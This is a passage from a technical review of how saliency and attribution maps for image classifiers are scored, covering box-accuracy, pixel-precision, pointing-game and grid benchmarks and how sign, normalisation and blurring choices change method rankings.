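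The formula also allows a different threshold for each pass mark, so the final score can be higher than any single threshold achieves. Suppose a method's accuracies at the three pass marks are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with a low threshold and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 with a higher one. MaxBoxAccV2 averages the best accuracy at each pass mark (0.9, 0.6 and 0.3) to give 0.60, while the higher threshold alone averages 0.53 and the low one 0.50.

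For images with pixel masks, Choe and colleagues use pixel average precision (PxAP) and draw no box. They pool the pixels of all test images, compute precision and recall at each threshold, and add up

$$\text{PxAP} = \sum_l \text{precision}(\tau_l)\,\big[\text{recall}(\tau_l) - \text{recall}(\tau_{l-1})\big]$$

with the thresholds running from high to low. If precision is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 at thresholds where recall is 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, PxAP is $0.40 + 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.78$. Pooling gives large objects more weight because they have more pixels. A later variant, mPxAP, computes the score for each class and averages over classes.

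### Six methods on equal terms

Choe and colleagues retrained CAM and the five newer methods with three network architectures on ImageNet, CUB and a subset of OpenImages. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and used the same annotated images for every method to choose among them. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the journal version, repeats the comparison with the newer measures. The table gives CAM's average score and each newer method's difference from it in percentage points.

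| Method | MaxBoxAcc and PxAP | MaxBoxAccV2 and mPxAP | The same, dividing by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| HaS | +0.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 | −5.4 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

They concluded that the field had made no significant progress since CAM. A different method comes first in each column, but CAM is only 0.2 points behind where it doesn't lead. That gap means little, because HaS ranged from 4.4 points below CAM to 5.2 above it on CUB, depending on the architecture.

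Normalisation had a larger effect on CUB than is visible in the averages. With min–max normalisation, CAM had the highest mPxAP. When Choe and colleagues divided by the maximum instead, CutMix, HaS and SPG scored higher than CAM, by 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2 points respectively. This is strictly a rank reversal only if they kept the same trained models, which is unclear from the paper.

Tuning the threshold can't cancel the effect of normalisation, because normalisation rescales each image differently. Suppose background, body and head score 0, 5 and 10 in one image and 6, 9 and 10 in another. After division by the maximum, the background in the second image is at 0.6 and the body in the first is at 0.5, so no single threshold separates object from background in both. Min–max normalisation puts both backgrounds at 0 and the bodies at 0.5 and 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 works for both. With strongly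 negative scores, as in the 36-pixel example, min–max normalisation can be the worse choice.

The change from MaxBoxAcc to MaxBoxAccV2 also seems to have reordered methods. *MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) compares the two measures in a table. With a VGG16 network on CUB, ACoL is 1.2 points above CAM on the old measure and 6.3 points below it on the new one. But Choe and colleagues also changed which checkpoint they evaluated. They used the one with the best localisation on annotated images for the old measure and the final one for the new measure, because they had come to regard the early peaks as noise. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to the measure.

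### What a box in the middle of the image achieves

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, tested saliency maps on ImageNet against two baselines that ignore the content of the image. One is a centred rectangle covering half of the image, and the other is a box round the whole image. A box counts as an error unless its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5.

| Method | Localisation error |
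|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | 36.9% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% |
| Plain gradient | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% |
| Centred box | 46.3% |
| CAM | 48.1% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 57.8% |
| Whole image | 59.7% |

The centred box beat both CAM and LRP. The whole-image box succeeds whenever the object's box fills more than half of the image, so the table implies that this happens in about 40 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The centred box can succeed with smaller objects. If the object's box lies inside it and covers a share $b$ of the image, the IoU is $b/0.5$, which exceeds 0.5 when $b$ is more than a quarter. If the object's box surrounds the centred box without filling the image, the centred box always succeeds.

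The saliency methods' error rates differ partly because their maps were thresholded differently. Dabkowski and Gal thresholded their own maps at 0.5 and drew a box around everything that remained, so stray pixels can enlarge the box. For the earlier methods, they took error rates from a paper by other researchers, who had tried several ways of thresholding and obtained slightly lower errors than those originally published.

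In the journal version, Choe and colleagues found the opposite order for the plain gradient and CAM. On OpenImages, the plain gradient had an mPxAP of 54.8, Integrated Gradients 57.5 and CAM 60.5. The cause is uncertain because the networks and images also differ. One possibility is that a box includes the gaps between scattered gradient pixels, while mPxAP scores each pixel separately. However, Choe and colleagues blurred the gradient maps heavily, which would have filled some of those gaps.

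The paper's own baseline was a round blob in the middle of every image, bright at the centre and fading outwards. Its width doesn't affect the score, because tuning the threshold sets the size of the selected region. The blob had an mPxAP of 46.7 on OpenImages. SmoothGrad scored 44.4 in the paper's table, below the blob, but 49.6 in the text, above it. On CUB, where most birds are near the centre, 66 per cent of the randomly chosen training settings in the original comparison did worse than the blob.

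### Scoring a map by cropping the image

Dabkowski and Gal also proposed a measure that needs no annotated box. They crop the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, stretch the crop to the network's input size and record the probability of the class. With $a$ as the crop's share of the image area and $p$ as the probability, the score is

$$s(a, p) = \log\big(\max(a,\, 0.05)\big) - \log(p)$$

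A lower score is better, and a good map leads to a small crop that the classifier still recognises. The metric uses a crop instead of blacking out the background to avoid the artefacts that affect removal tests. The floor of 0.05 keeps very small crops from producing extreme scores.

Above that floor, the score equals $\log(a/p)$, so halving the area offsets halving the probability. A crop of half the image with a probability of 0.9 scores −0.59. A crop of a tenth of the image with a probability of 0.2 scores −0.69, which is better, even though the classifier assigns the class a much lower probability.

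With the GoogLeNet network, the whole image scored 1.366, the centred box 0.645, the plain gradient 0.451, excitation backpropagation 0.415 and the masking network 0.318. Boxes drawn by people scored 0.284. The order is the same as for localisation error. Almost all of the centred box's advantage over the whole image comes from its area, since $\log 0.5$ is −0.693 and the average of $-\log p$ fell only from 1.366 to 1.338. The masking network's good score is also less surprising because Dabkowski and Gal trained it to find small regions that preserve the class.

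### Choosing the threshold with forbidden labels

The crop score needs only a class label, whereas MaxBoxAcc needs true boxes to find the best threshold. Choe and colleagues argue that some boxes are unavoidable. Lakes appear in most duck photographs, while a webbed foot could also belong to a goose. If a patch of water is better evidence for "duck" than a foot is, a map that scores patches by the strength of their evidence ranks the water above the foot, so no threshold can select the whole duck without also selecting that water.

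*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) objects that the usual protocol relies on localisation labels, which the task forbids. The protocol uses annotated validation images to choose the model and the test images' own boxes to choose the threshold, so it can't be followed with only image labels. Choe and colleagues had already shown that anyone who has boxes would do better to train on them. In the journal comparison, a simple network trained on the boxes set aside for tuning averaged 72.3, against 64.5 for CAM.

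Murtaza and colleagues tested eight methods, including four newer ones. Of these four, NL-CCAM combines the maps of several classes, and TS-CAM, SCM and SAT use transformers. The table gives box accuracy on CUB for models chosen by classification accuracy alone. The paper doesn't label the right-hand scores clearly, but its discussion indicates they come from Otsu's method, which needs no box annotations.

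| Method | Threshold tuned with boxes | Otsu's method |
|---|---|---|
| SCM | 88.5 | 30.8 |
| TS-CAM | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| SAT | 79.7 | 69.6 |
| ADL | 67.8 | 41.0 |
| HaS | 67.6 | 37.0 |
| CAM | 67.0 | 33.0 |
| ACoL | 66.6 | 46.6 |
| NL-CCAM | 64.2 | 52.7 |

SCM drops from first place to last, and NL-CCAM rises from last to second. The models behind the two columns may have been trained with different settings, but the gaps are too wide to dismiss. By contrast, Otsu's method hardly changed the ranking in the corrected backdoor benchmark of Ya and colleagues, where the triggers were tiny and the best maps consisted of flat blocks.

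The threshold matters much more here than the choice of model. Using boxes to choose the model as well would raise CAM's score only from 67.0 to 70.4.

However, using the test images' own boxes adds little. When Murtaza and colleagues used annotated validation images to choose both the model and the threshold, CAM still scored 69.2. They also tested automatically generated boxes as a substitute for annotation. Boxes from a region proposal network gave 68.9, and boxes from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, gave 68.0. Boxes from Selective Search, an older algorithm that involves no training, gave only 22.8. The average IoU between Selective Search's boxes and the true boxes was 40 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the other two methods. The region proposal network had learned from human-drawn boxes in other datasets, so using it still depends on human annotation.

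Tuning the threshold on annotated boxes overstates the accuracy that a user without boxes would get. This matters less in a benchmark of saliency methods, where the boxes are already available and tuning shows whether a map can separate the object from its surroundings at any threshold.

### What the pass mark hides

Murtaza and colleagues also criticise the IoU threshold of 0.5, because boxes with IoUs of 1 and 49.9 per cent both score zero, while boxes at 50.1 and 99.99 per cent both get full credit. They contrast the MaxBoxAcc of 98.45 per cent that SAT's inventors reported on CUB with an average IoU of 73.12 per cent. The MaxBoxAcc suggests that CUB is almost solved, although the average IoU suggests that the boxes are still loose. However, the two figures come from different training runs. In the run by Murtaza and colleagues, SAT's MaxBoxAcc was 92.14 per cent, and one of their tables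 gives its IoU as 73.67 per cent.

Average IoU is box accuracy averaged over every possible pass mark:

$$\text{mean IoU}(\tau) = \int_0^1 \text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta)\, d\delta$$

MaxBoxAccV2, with its three pass marks, is a step in this direction, although it tunes the threshold separately for each.

The pass mark changed the scores much more than the ranking. In the main comparison by Murtaza and colleagues, the eight methods rank in the same order on CUB by MaxBoxAcc and by average IoU. On ImageNet, HaS moves from fifth place by MaxBoxAcc to third by average IoU, and SCM and NL-CCAM swap the last two places. An appendix lists ADL's IoU on CUB as 59.12 instead of 60.12. One of these figures may be a misprint, and the lower one would put ADL behind HaS.

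### Localisation results after 2020

The finding of no progress beyond CAM applies to methods from 2017 to 2019. Wang and colleagues later adjusted the last layer's weights so that the map covers more of the object and less of the background. With VGG16, they reported MaxBoxAccV2 gains over CAM of 2.2 points on ImageNet and 6.5 on CUB. With ResNet-50, the gains were 2.0 and 4.3. In tests by Murtaza and colleagues, MaxBoxAcc on ImageNet rose from 64.1 per cent for CAM to 70.1 for SAT, but SAT also uses a newer type of network, so the gain may not be due entirely to the method.

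Recent papers still differ in how they handle thresholds. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports top-1 and top-5 localisation on ImageNet at a box-overlap pass mark of 0.5. The scores depend on the map threshold, but Region-CAM beat the three comparison methods at every threshold tried, which is stronger evidence than a lead at one setting. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) reports results on CUB at pass marks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and underlines the values whose trends disagree across them.

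More precise maps don't always get higher box scores. When branches partly hide a bird, *TriLite* (2026) gives them little or no activation, so the map breaks into pieces and the boxes cover only part of the bird. Drawing one box round all the pieces raised accuracy on CUB by 0.7 points when the class was known. The main results leave this step out to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair.

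Other researchers now use boxes openly during training. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026), MaxBoxAccV2 on CUB was 0.588 without box training, 0.631 with boxes for 400 images (a tenth of those available), and 0.663 with all of them. The paper lists SAT and TS-CAM separately as references because their maps explain the true class, while its own Grad-CAM maps explain the predicted class.

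## Scores that sum attribution inside a region without a threshold

Choe and colleagues evaluated each method at its best threshold. Other benchmarks score the saliency map without a threshold, by where its highest pixel lies or how much of its total attribution falls inside the ground-truth region.

### The pointing game

The pointing game scores a method by the share of its maps whose highest-valued pixel lies inside the labelled object. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, credit the game to Zhang and colleagues. It is equivalent to top-M selection with M equal to 1, so the score depends only on the order of the pixel values.

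Li and colleagues used the game to test seven methods on two photo collections, COCO and PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM and RISE did best. RISE is a perturbation-based method that covers the image with many random masks and sums them, weighting each mask by the model's output for the masked image.

Because the first measure uses only one pixel of the map, Li and colleagues added a second, the precision of the pixels above half of the map's maximum. RISE came last on the second measure, and Grad-CAM did well on both.

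Li and colleagues suspect that RISE suffers because masked images look unlike the model's training data. Simple arithmetic offers another explanation. Suppose each mask shows any given pixel half of the time. A pixel's score is then proportional to the model's average output over the masks that show it. For a background pixel with no effect, that is just the overall average $\bar{f}$, and

$$\bar{f} = \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{shown}} + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{hidden}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{shown}}$$

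where $f_{\text{shown}}$ and $f_{\text{hidden}}$ are the average outputs with the map's highest pixel shown and hidden. Probabilities can't be negative, so an irrelevant pixel gets at least half of the maximum score. A cut-off at half of the maximum would therefore select most of the background, unless someone first shifted the map so that its lowest value was zero. The highest pixel can still be in the right place.

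### Three ways to compute a share

The share of attribution that falls inside a region uses the whole map, but it again depends on how signs are handled. Suppose method A gives scores of +5 and −4 inside the region and +1 outside, while method B gives +3 inside and +1 outside.

| Share inside the region | Method A | Method B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scores only | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/4 = 0.75 | A |
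| Absolute scores | 9/10 = 0.90 | 3/4 = 0.75 | A |
| Net scores | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | B |

The positive share leaves out the −4, the absolute share counts it as +4, which raises the score, and the net share subtracts it. In the pointing game with signed scores, both methods get a hit. The net share is also awkward to average over images because it can fall outside the range 0 to 1. For example, a map with +3 inside the region and −1 outside has a net share of 1.5.

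Min–max normalisation changes the shares of a signed map, as it does in Huang and Liu's RCAP, so it can reverse the order by positive share. If A's map has 100 pixels and the other 97 are zero, subtracting the minimum gives the region 9 out of a total of 402, and A's share drops from 0.83 to 0.02. B has no negative scores, so its share stays at 0.75.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, used two measures that treat signs differently. One is the share of a map's attribution that lies inside the object's bounding box. The other is the share of the attribution inside the box that is positive. They tested eight methods on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. These are the results for five of the methods:

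| Method | In the box, ordinary | Positive, ordinary | In the box, adversarial | Positive, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

On the ordinary network, SmoothGrad ranks first of the eight methods by the first measure and ties for last by the second. Random signs would produce a value of 0.50. But a gradient can be negative at a pixel whose darkness supports the prediction, so a low positive share isn't necessarily a fault. Wang and colleagues themselves call the assumption behind the measure naive.

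The high positive share of Wang and colleagues' own boundary-based method may partly follow from its construction. Its path starts from a nearby image that the model classifies differently, instead of from a black image. A search for such an image typically moves pixels against the gradient, so the difference between the original image and the starting point tends to have the same sign as the gradient. The product of the two then tends to be positive both inside and outside the box. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the starting point contributes to the high share.

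On the ordinary network, the methods have similar shares of their attribution inside the box. A uniform map's share would equal the fraction of the image that the box covers. If the boxes covered half of the image on average, that map would score 0.50, the same as Integrated Gradients.

Dividing by a map's total attribution can also change the ranking. Li and colleagues pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. A good map should give the object's pixels more attribution for the first classifier than for the second. Grad-CAM had the largest difference in average attribution. When Li and colleagues instead measured the object's attribution relative to the whole map, Grad-CAM came last of the five methods tested on ResNet-50.

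They made the change because Grad-CAM tends to assign higher scores everywhere. Suppose Grad-CAM averages 0.8 on the object and 0.5 elsewhere, while another method averages 0.3 and 0.05. Grad-CAM has more attribution on the object, but the other method's map is more concentrated there. On VGG-16, where its grid is finer, Grad-CAM was competitive on the relative measure too.

### Four photographs in a grid

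A bounding box can't show whether the model used the surroundings. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, reduce this problem by joining four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid. The map for one class should highlight the photograph of that class, including its background. If $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero, the score for photograph $x_i$ is

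$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. If no pixel is positive, the score is 0. The test comes from earlier work by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, who called it the grid pointing game, although it measures a share of attribution rather than the position of the highest pixel.

Rao and colleagues built 500 grids from ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, and explained all four classes in each grid. They took absolute values for the plain gradient and guided backpropagation but not for the other methods. The ranking therefore compares the absolute share of some methods with the positive share of others. Method A in the earlier example would score 0.90 under one rule and 0.83 under the other.

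When Rao and colleagues computed maps for the input pixels, the gradient-based methods scored little better than a uniform map. Grad-CAM did well, but its lead came largely from being computed, as usual, at the last convolutional layer. When they applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to that layer's activations and enlarged the maps, both performed about as well as Grad-CAM. At the input, Grad-CAM's median score was below that of a uniform map.

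RISE did poorly at every layer. Under the earlier assumptions, an irrelevant pixel gets at least half the maximum score. Even if every pixel in the target photograph had the maximum and every other pixel had half of it, RISE would score only $1/(1 + 3 \times 0.5) = 0.40$.

Attribution outside the target photograph can be correct. In one grid, two photographs showed different species of dog, and features of one dog affected the output for the other. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test in which they cut the connections between each class output and the other photographs, so any attribution outside the target is certainly wrong.

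Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were almost perfect on this test even at the input, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM did worse than on the ordinary grid because it averages gradients over the whole feature map, which removes the information about which photograph they came from. Two of the four photographs belonged to the same class, and Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could influence the output. Grad-CAM and input-level Integrated Gradients therefore swapped order between the tests, but this isn't strictly a rank reversal because the second test alters the network.

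### What smoothing does before the signs disappear

Rao and colleagues also blurred the maps of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input with a Gaussian filter. On the VGG11 network, the scores of both methods rose as the filter grew. With a filter 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients at the input overtook Grad-CAM at the last layer.

Blurring moves attribution without changing its total, apart from effects at the edges of the image. It can raise the score so much only because negative values are set to zero afterwards. Suppose the pixels in the target photograph alternate between +3 and −1, and those in the other three photographs alternate between +1 and −3. The table gives the average value per pixel after each procedure, ignoring the borders between photographs.

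| Procedure | Target | Each other photograph | Share in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negatives to zero | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Set negatives to zero, then blur | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Blur, then set negatives to zero | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Take absolute values, then blur | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |

Blurring a map before taking absolute values lets nearby positive and negative scores cancel, leaving the net contribution of each neighbourhood. A benchmark that blurs all maps after taking absolute values, as Siegel and colleagues did with brain scans, gives signed methods none of this advantage because no negative scores remain to cancel the positive ones.

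The improvement also depended on the network. On ResNet-18, blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a layer type that ResNet-18 has and their VGG11 lacks. It centres activations around zero, which effectively randomises the signs of the contributions to the next layer and moves information about the direction of the effect into the biases. When they added batch normalisation to VGG11, the systematic gain for gradient times input disappeared there too.

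This fits the decomposition behind FullGrad, in which the output equals the sum of gradient times input plus a sum over the biases. If the bias terms account for much of the output, summing gradient times input over a neighbourhood gives the wrong total. Integrated Gradients may avoid this problem because its scores sum to the full change in output from the baseline, whatever the biases are.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same pattern on larger networks. In both papers they measured how similarly Grad-CAM and the blurred maps ranked the individual grid images. These are the rank correlations between Grad-CAM's scores at the last layer and the other methods' scores at the input:

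| Method and network | No blur | 33 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
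| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A high correlation means that the two methods succeed and fail on the same images, but it doesn't show that either is right. The methods looked very different before blurring, so a correlation of 0.80 afterwards suggests that much of their disagreement was pixel-level noise.

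The width of the blur filter is a hyperparameter, although the extended paper describes the blur as needing no choice of hyperparameters. The best width depends on the size of the ground-truth region. Each photograph in the grid is 224 pixels wide, so the largest filter is wider than the target. After a 129-pixel blur, a map spread evenly over one photograph would keep about 0.9 of its attribution inside the target region, while a map that marked a 20×20 trigger perfectly would keep only about 0.06. Blurring that improves a method's rank on the grid could therefore lower it sharply on a backdoor benchmark.

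### A method that favours positive contributions

The extended paper also tested LRP, which outperformed every other method on the grid and did well at all layers. Rao and colleagues say this is partly because the score counts only positive attribution, and their main version of LRP passes only positive contributions back through most of the network.

They checked this by varying $\gamma$, which sets how much extra weight LRP gives to positive contributions. LRP localised well with $\gamma$ at 0.1 or more, but poorly at 0.01 or below, especially at the input. Favouring positive contributions preserves the signs that the map has at the last layer, where most methods already localise well. However, the map then omits part of the computation, the negative contributions between the last layer and the input.

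Rao and colleagues also built a network for which such a map is badly wrong. They took the version with disconnected photographs and added two neurons that collect those photographs' activations, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network's outputs don't change. But this version of LRP passes attribution only through the positive neuron, and nearly all of the attribution moved to the disconnected photographs, which can't affect the output. The example is artificial, but it proves that a high score on the grid doesn't guarantee that this version of LRP reflects what the model computes.

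### Adding up the colour channels

The rule for combining a gradient map's colour channels can also change which method has the larger share. Suppose methods C and D both have channel scores of +1, +1 and 0 at a pixel outside the region. At the only pixel inside the region, C has +4, −2 and −1, and D has +1, +1 and +1.

| Pooling rule | Share of C | Share of D | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the channels, then drop negatives | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/5 = 0.60 | D |
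| Drop negatives, then add | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/5 = 0.60 | C |
| Take absolute values, then add | 7/9 = 0.78 | 3/5 = 0.60 | C |
| Keep the largest magnitude | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/2 = 0.50 | C |

Adding the signed channels first is well justified for Integrated Gradients because it preserves the total change in output, but for plain gradients it can cancel real sensitivity to colour.

Rao and colleagues summed attribution across the colour channels for every method and didn't test other rules, so their results can't show how often the choice of rule changes the ranking of real methods. The choice should matter only when comparing methods that score each channel separately. It shouldn't affect Grad-CAM, which has no colour channels to pool, or occlusion, which normally hides all three at once.

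### Subtracting the average class

A map may also go through a correction for evidence that many classes share. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, compute a score $\Phi_i^c$ for class $c$ at each position $i$ of the last convolutional layer, using Grad-CAM's weighted sum without its final ReLU. They then subtract the average over all $K$ classes and set negative results to zero:

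$$w_i^c = \max\Big(\Phi_i^c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'=1}^{K} \Phi_i^{c'},\; 0\Big)$$

These weights determine how much each position contributes to the final map. A constructed example with one position on the object and two on the background shows the effect of each of the two steps separately.

| Scores | Object | Background 1 | Background 2 | Positive share | Absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
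| Raw | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Average over classes | 1 | 3 | 2 | | |
| Centred | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Centred and clamped at zero | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Centring removes the first background position because that position supports all classes equally. Clamping raises the absolute share but doesn't change the positive share, which already ignores negative values. The order of operations matters in the full method, as it does with blurring. Kim and colleagues clamp the weights before spreading them to the pixels, so negative evidence at one position can't cancel positive evidence from another.

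The centring step also changes which output the map explains. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is linear in the class score, so subtracting the average map gives exactly the map for the class's logit minus the average logit. A benchmark that compares a centred map with ordinary Grad-CAM therefore compares explanations of two different outputs. Centring Grad-CAM as well would show how much of any difference comes from this step.

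### Distance to the mask

Another score that needs no threshold is the pixel-wise L1 distance, the average absolute difference between the map and a mask that is 1 on the ground-truth region and 0 elsewhere. Lower is better. Let the region be a trigger that covers a share $t$ of the image, and let the map have values between 0 and 1, with an average of $u$ on the trigger and $v$ elsewhere. Then

$$\text{distance} = t\,(1 - u) + (1 - t)\,v$$

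If the trigger covers 2 per cent of the image, a blank map scores 0.02. A map that is 1 on the whole trigger and averages 0.05 elsewhere gets a worse score, $0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.049$, even though it is 20 times as bright on the trigger as on the background.

Rewriting the formula shows when this happens. If $T = tu + (1-t)v$ is the map's average value and $s = tu/T$ is the share of its attribution on the trigger, then

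$$\text{distance} = t + T\,(1 - 2s)$$

A map beats the blank one only if more than half of its attribution lies on the trigger. In the example, this share $s$ is 0.29. Dimming the whole map always improves the score when $s$ is below one half, and brightening it always does when $s$ is above. Two methods with the same share can therefore get different distances because of normalisation alone. If a single extreme pixel sets the maximum, dividing by that maximum dims the rest of the map, which improves the distance when $s$ is below one half.

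An edge detector that missed the trigger completely and averaged 0.03 elsewhere would score 0.049, the same as the map that marks the trigger perfectly. A benchmark that uses this distance should report scores for a blank map and an edge detector next to those of the saliency methods. Under the rule that Rao and colleagues use for maps without positive values, a blank map gets a share of 0, the lowest possible score.

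## Comparison rules in recent benchmarks

The grid benchmark of Rao and colleagues mixed two sign rules. Two other benchmarks each apply a single rule to nearly every method, but they use different rules. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) keeps only positive scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes absolute values and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. Neither paper reports its ranking under the other's rule.

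### Positive scores only

LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, compares 17 methods on photographs, three-dimensional medical images and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). It uses 20 metrics in three groups: faithfulness to the model, robustness to small changes in the input, and complexity, where attributions spread over fewer pixels score better. Klein and colleagues rank the methods on each metric and average the ranks within each group.

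Klein and colleagues discard negative scores in LATEC because not all the methods produce them. Gradient methods give evidence for and against a class, while Grad-CAM and its relatives give only positive scores. Attention maps, which show how strongly a Transformer links the parts of its input, may highlight parts that have nothing to do with the class. Users want evidence for the class from all of these maps, so LATEC compares only that evidence. The exception is Grad-CAM and its relatives on Transformers, for which Klein and colleagues use absolute activations because the maps would otherwise often be empty.

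On photographs, Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, ranked first for faithfulness on both convolutional networks and Transformers. It also had the best average robustness rank of the 17 methods, 4.2. On point clouds, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 among 14 methods, and LIME led with 5.2. This result, from Klein and colleagues' own table, contradicts their claim that Expected Gradients ranks consistently among the top methods on both criteria.

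The robustness result also relies on three closely related metrics. Expected Gradients ranked first on all three, but ninth, seventh and sixth on the others. Counting the three as one metric would reduce its lead from about 1.3 ranks to about 0.6.

The rankings of some methods depended heavily on the metric. On photographs, occlusion ranked second or third on three of the 11 faithfulness metrics and sixteenth on another. One of the three metrics on which it ranked highly replaces whole patches of the image, much as occlusion does. For occlusion and three other methods, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27 per cent of cases.

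### Absolute values for every method

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks, including ResNet-50 and several kinds of Transformer, using photographs with object masks. They chose their rule because the methods' scores have very different scales and because gradient maps, unlike Grad-CAM maps, have signed values. They argue that after the rescaling, the metrics measure where the relevance in a map is located.

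Among the 11 methods that ran on every network, SmoothGrad had the best average rank in the pointing game, RISE was the most stable, and LIME gave the most concentrated maps. Pointing-game rankings on different networks correlated weakly, at 0.35 on average. Grad-CAM, for example, hit the object's box in 98 per cent of images on ResNet-50 but in 55 per cent on a version of EfficientViT, where a random point would hit it about 61 per cent of the time.

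They also scored six of the methods by the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, and concluded that Grad-CAM's dominance in the pointing game was largely an artefact of using boxes. Scores fell sharply under the new measure, with Grad-CAM dropping from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51 on the Swin-B network, but the order of the methods changed much less. VarGrad, which scores each pixel by the variance of its gradient over noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on four of the eight networks by the old measure and five by the new one. The new measure also used the whole map instead of the single highest pixel, so the boxes can't account for all of the difference.

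The benchmark is supposed to use 1,000 images throughout, but on five of the networks, 53 of the 55 pointing-game scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with only 50 images. If so, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, and many of the gaps between methods on those networks are noise.

RISE's concentration scores are also hard to reconcile with the stated rescaling. The measure is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all pixels have the same value and close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the map's total value. A map with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score 0.33, but RISE scored between 0.02 and 0.04. Scores that low fit a raw RISE map, which has a high background everywhere, so this metric may have been computed on maps that weren't rescaled.

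### How the opposite rules could change an order

The same measure shows how much could depend on the choice between these rules. Suppose the absolute map has a Gini coefficient of $G$, and a share $z$ of the scores was negative. If the negative and positive scores have the same spread of magnitudes, then setting the negatives to zero changes the coefficient to

$$G' = z + (1 - z)\,G$$

When absolute values were used, Grad-CAM's maps were more concentrated than those of Integrated Gradients on four of the eight networks. On the standard Transformer, ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM had a concentration score of 0.71 and Integrated Gradients had 0.65. If half of the Integrated Gradients attribution values were negative, discarding negative values would raise its score to 0.83 and leave Grad-CAM's unchanged. On this assumption, Integrated Gradients would lead on all eight networks.

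That agrees with LATEC, where the average complexity rank on photographs was 3 for Integrated Gradients and 12 for Grad-CAM. The agreement is only suggestive, because the benchmarks also used different networks and metrics.

### One rule for all, or the best rule for each

The argument for a uniform rule is that it tests every method in the same way and prevents anyone from favouring one, even by accident. If a benchmark measures how well maps locate the evidence for a class, a map that scores well only after its signs are removed should lose points, because it mixes up evidence for the class with evidence against it.

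But applying the same operation to every map doesn't produce the same quantity:

| Method | What positive scores show | What absolute scores show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Where brightening a pixel would raise the output | Where a small change in either direction would matter |
| Integrated Gradients | Which changes from the baseline raised the output | Which changes from the baseline moved the output either way |
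| Occlusion | Which patches lower the output when hidden | Which patches change the output when hidden |
| Grad-CAM, after its ReLU | The usual map | The same map |

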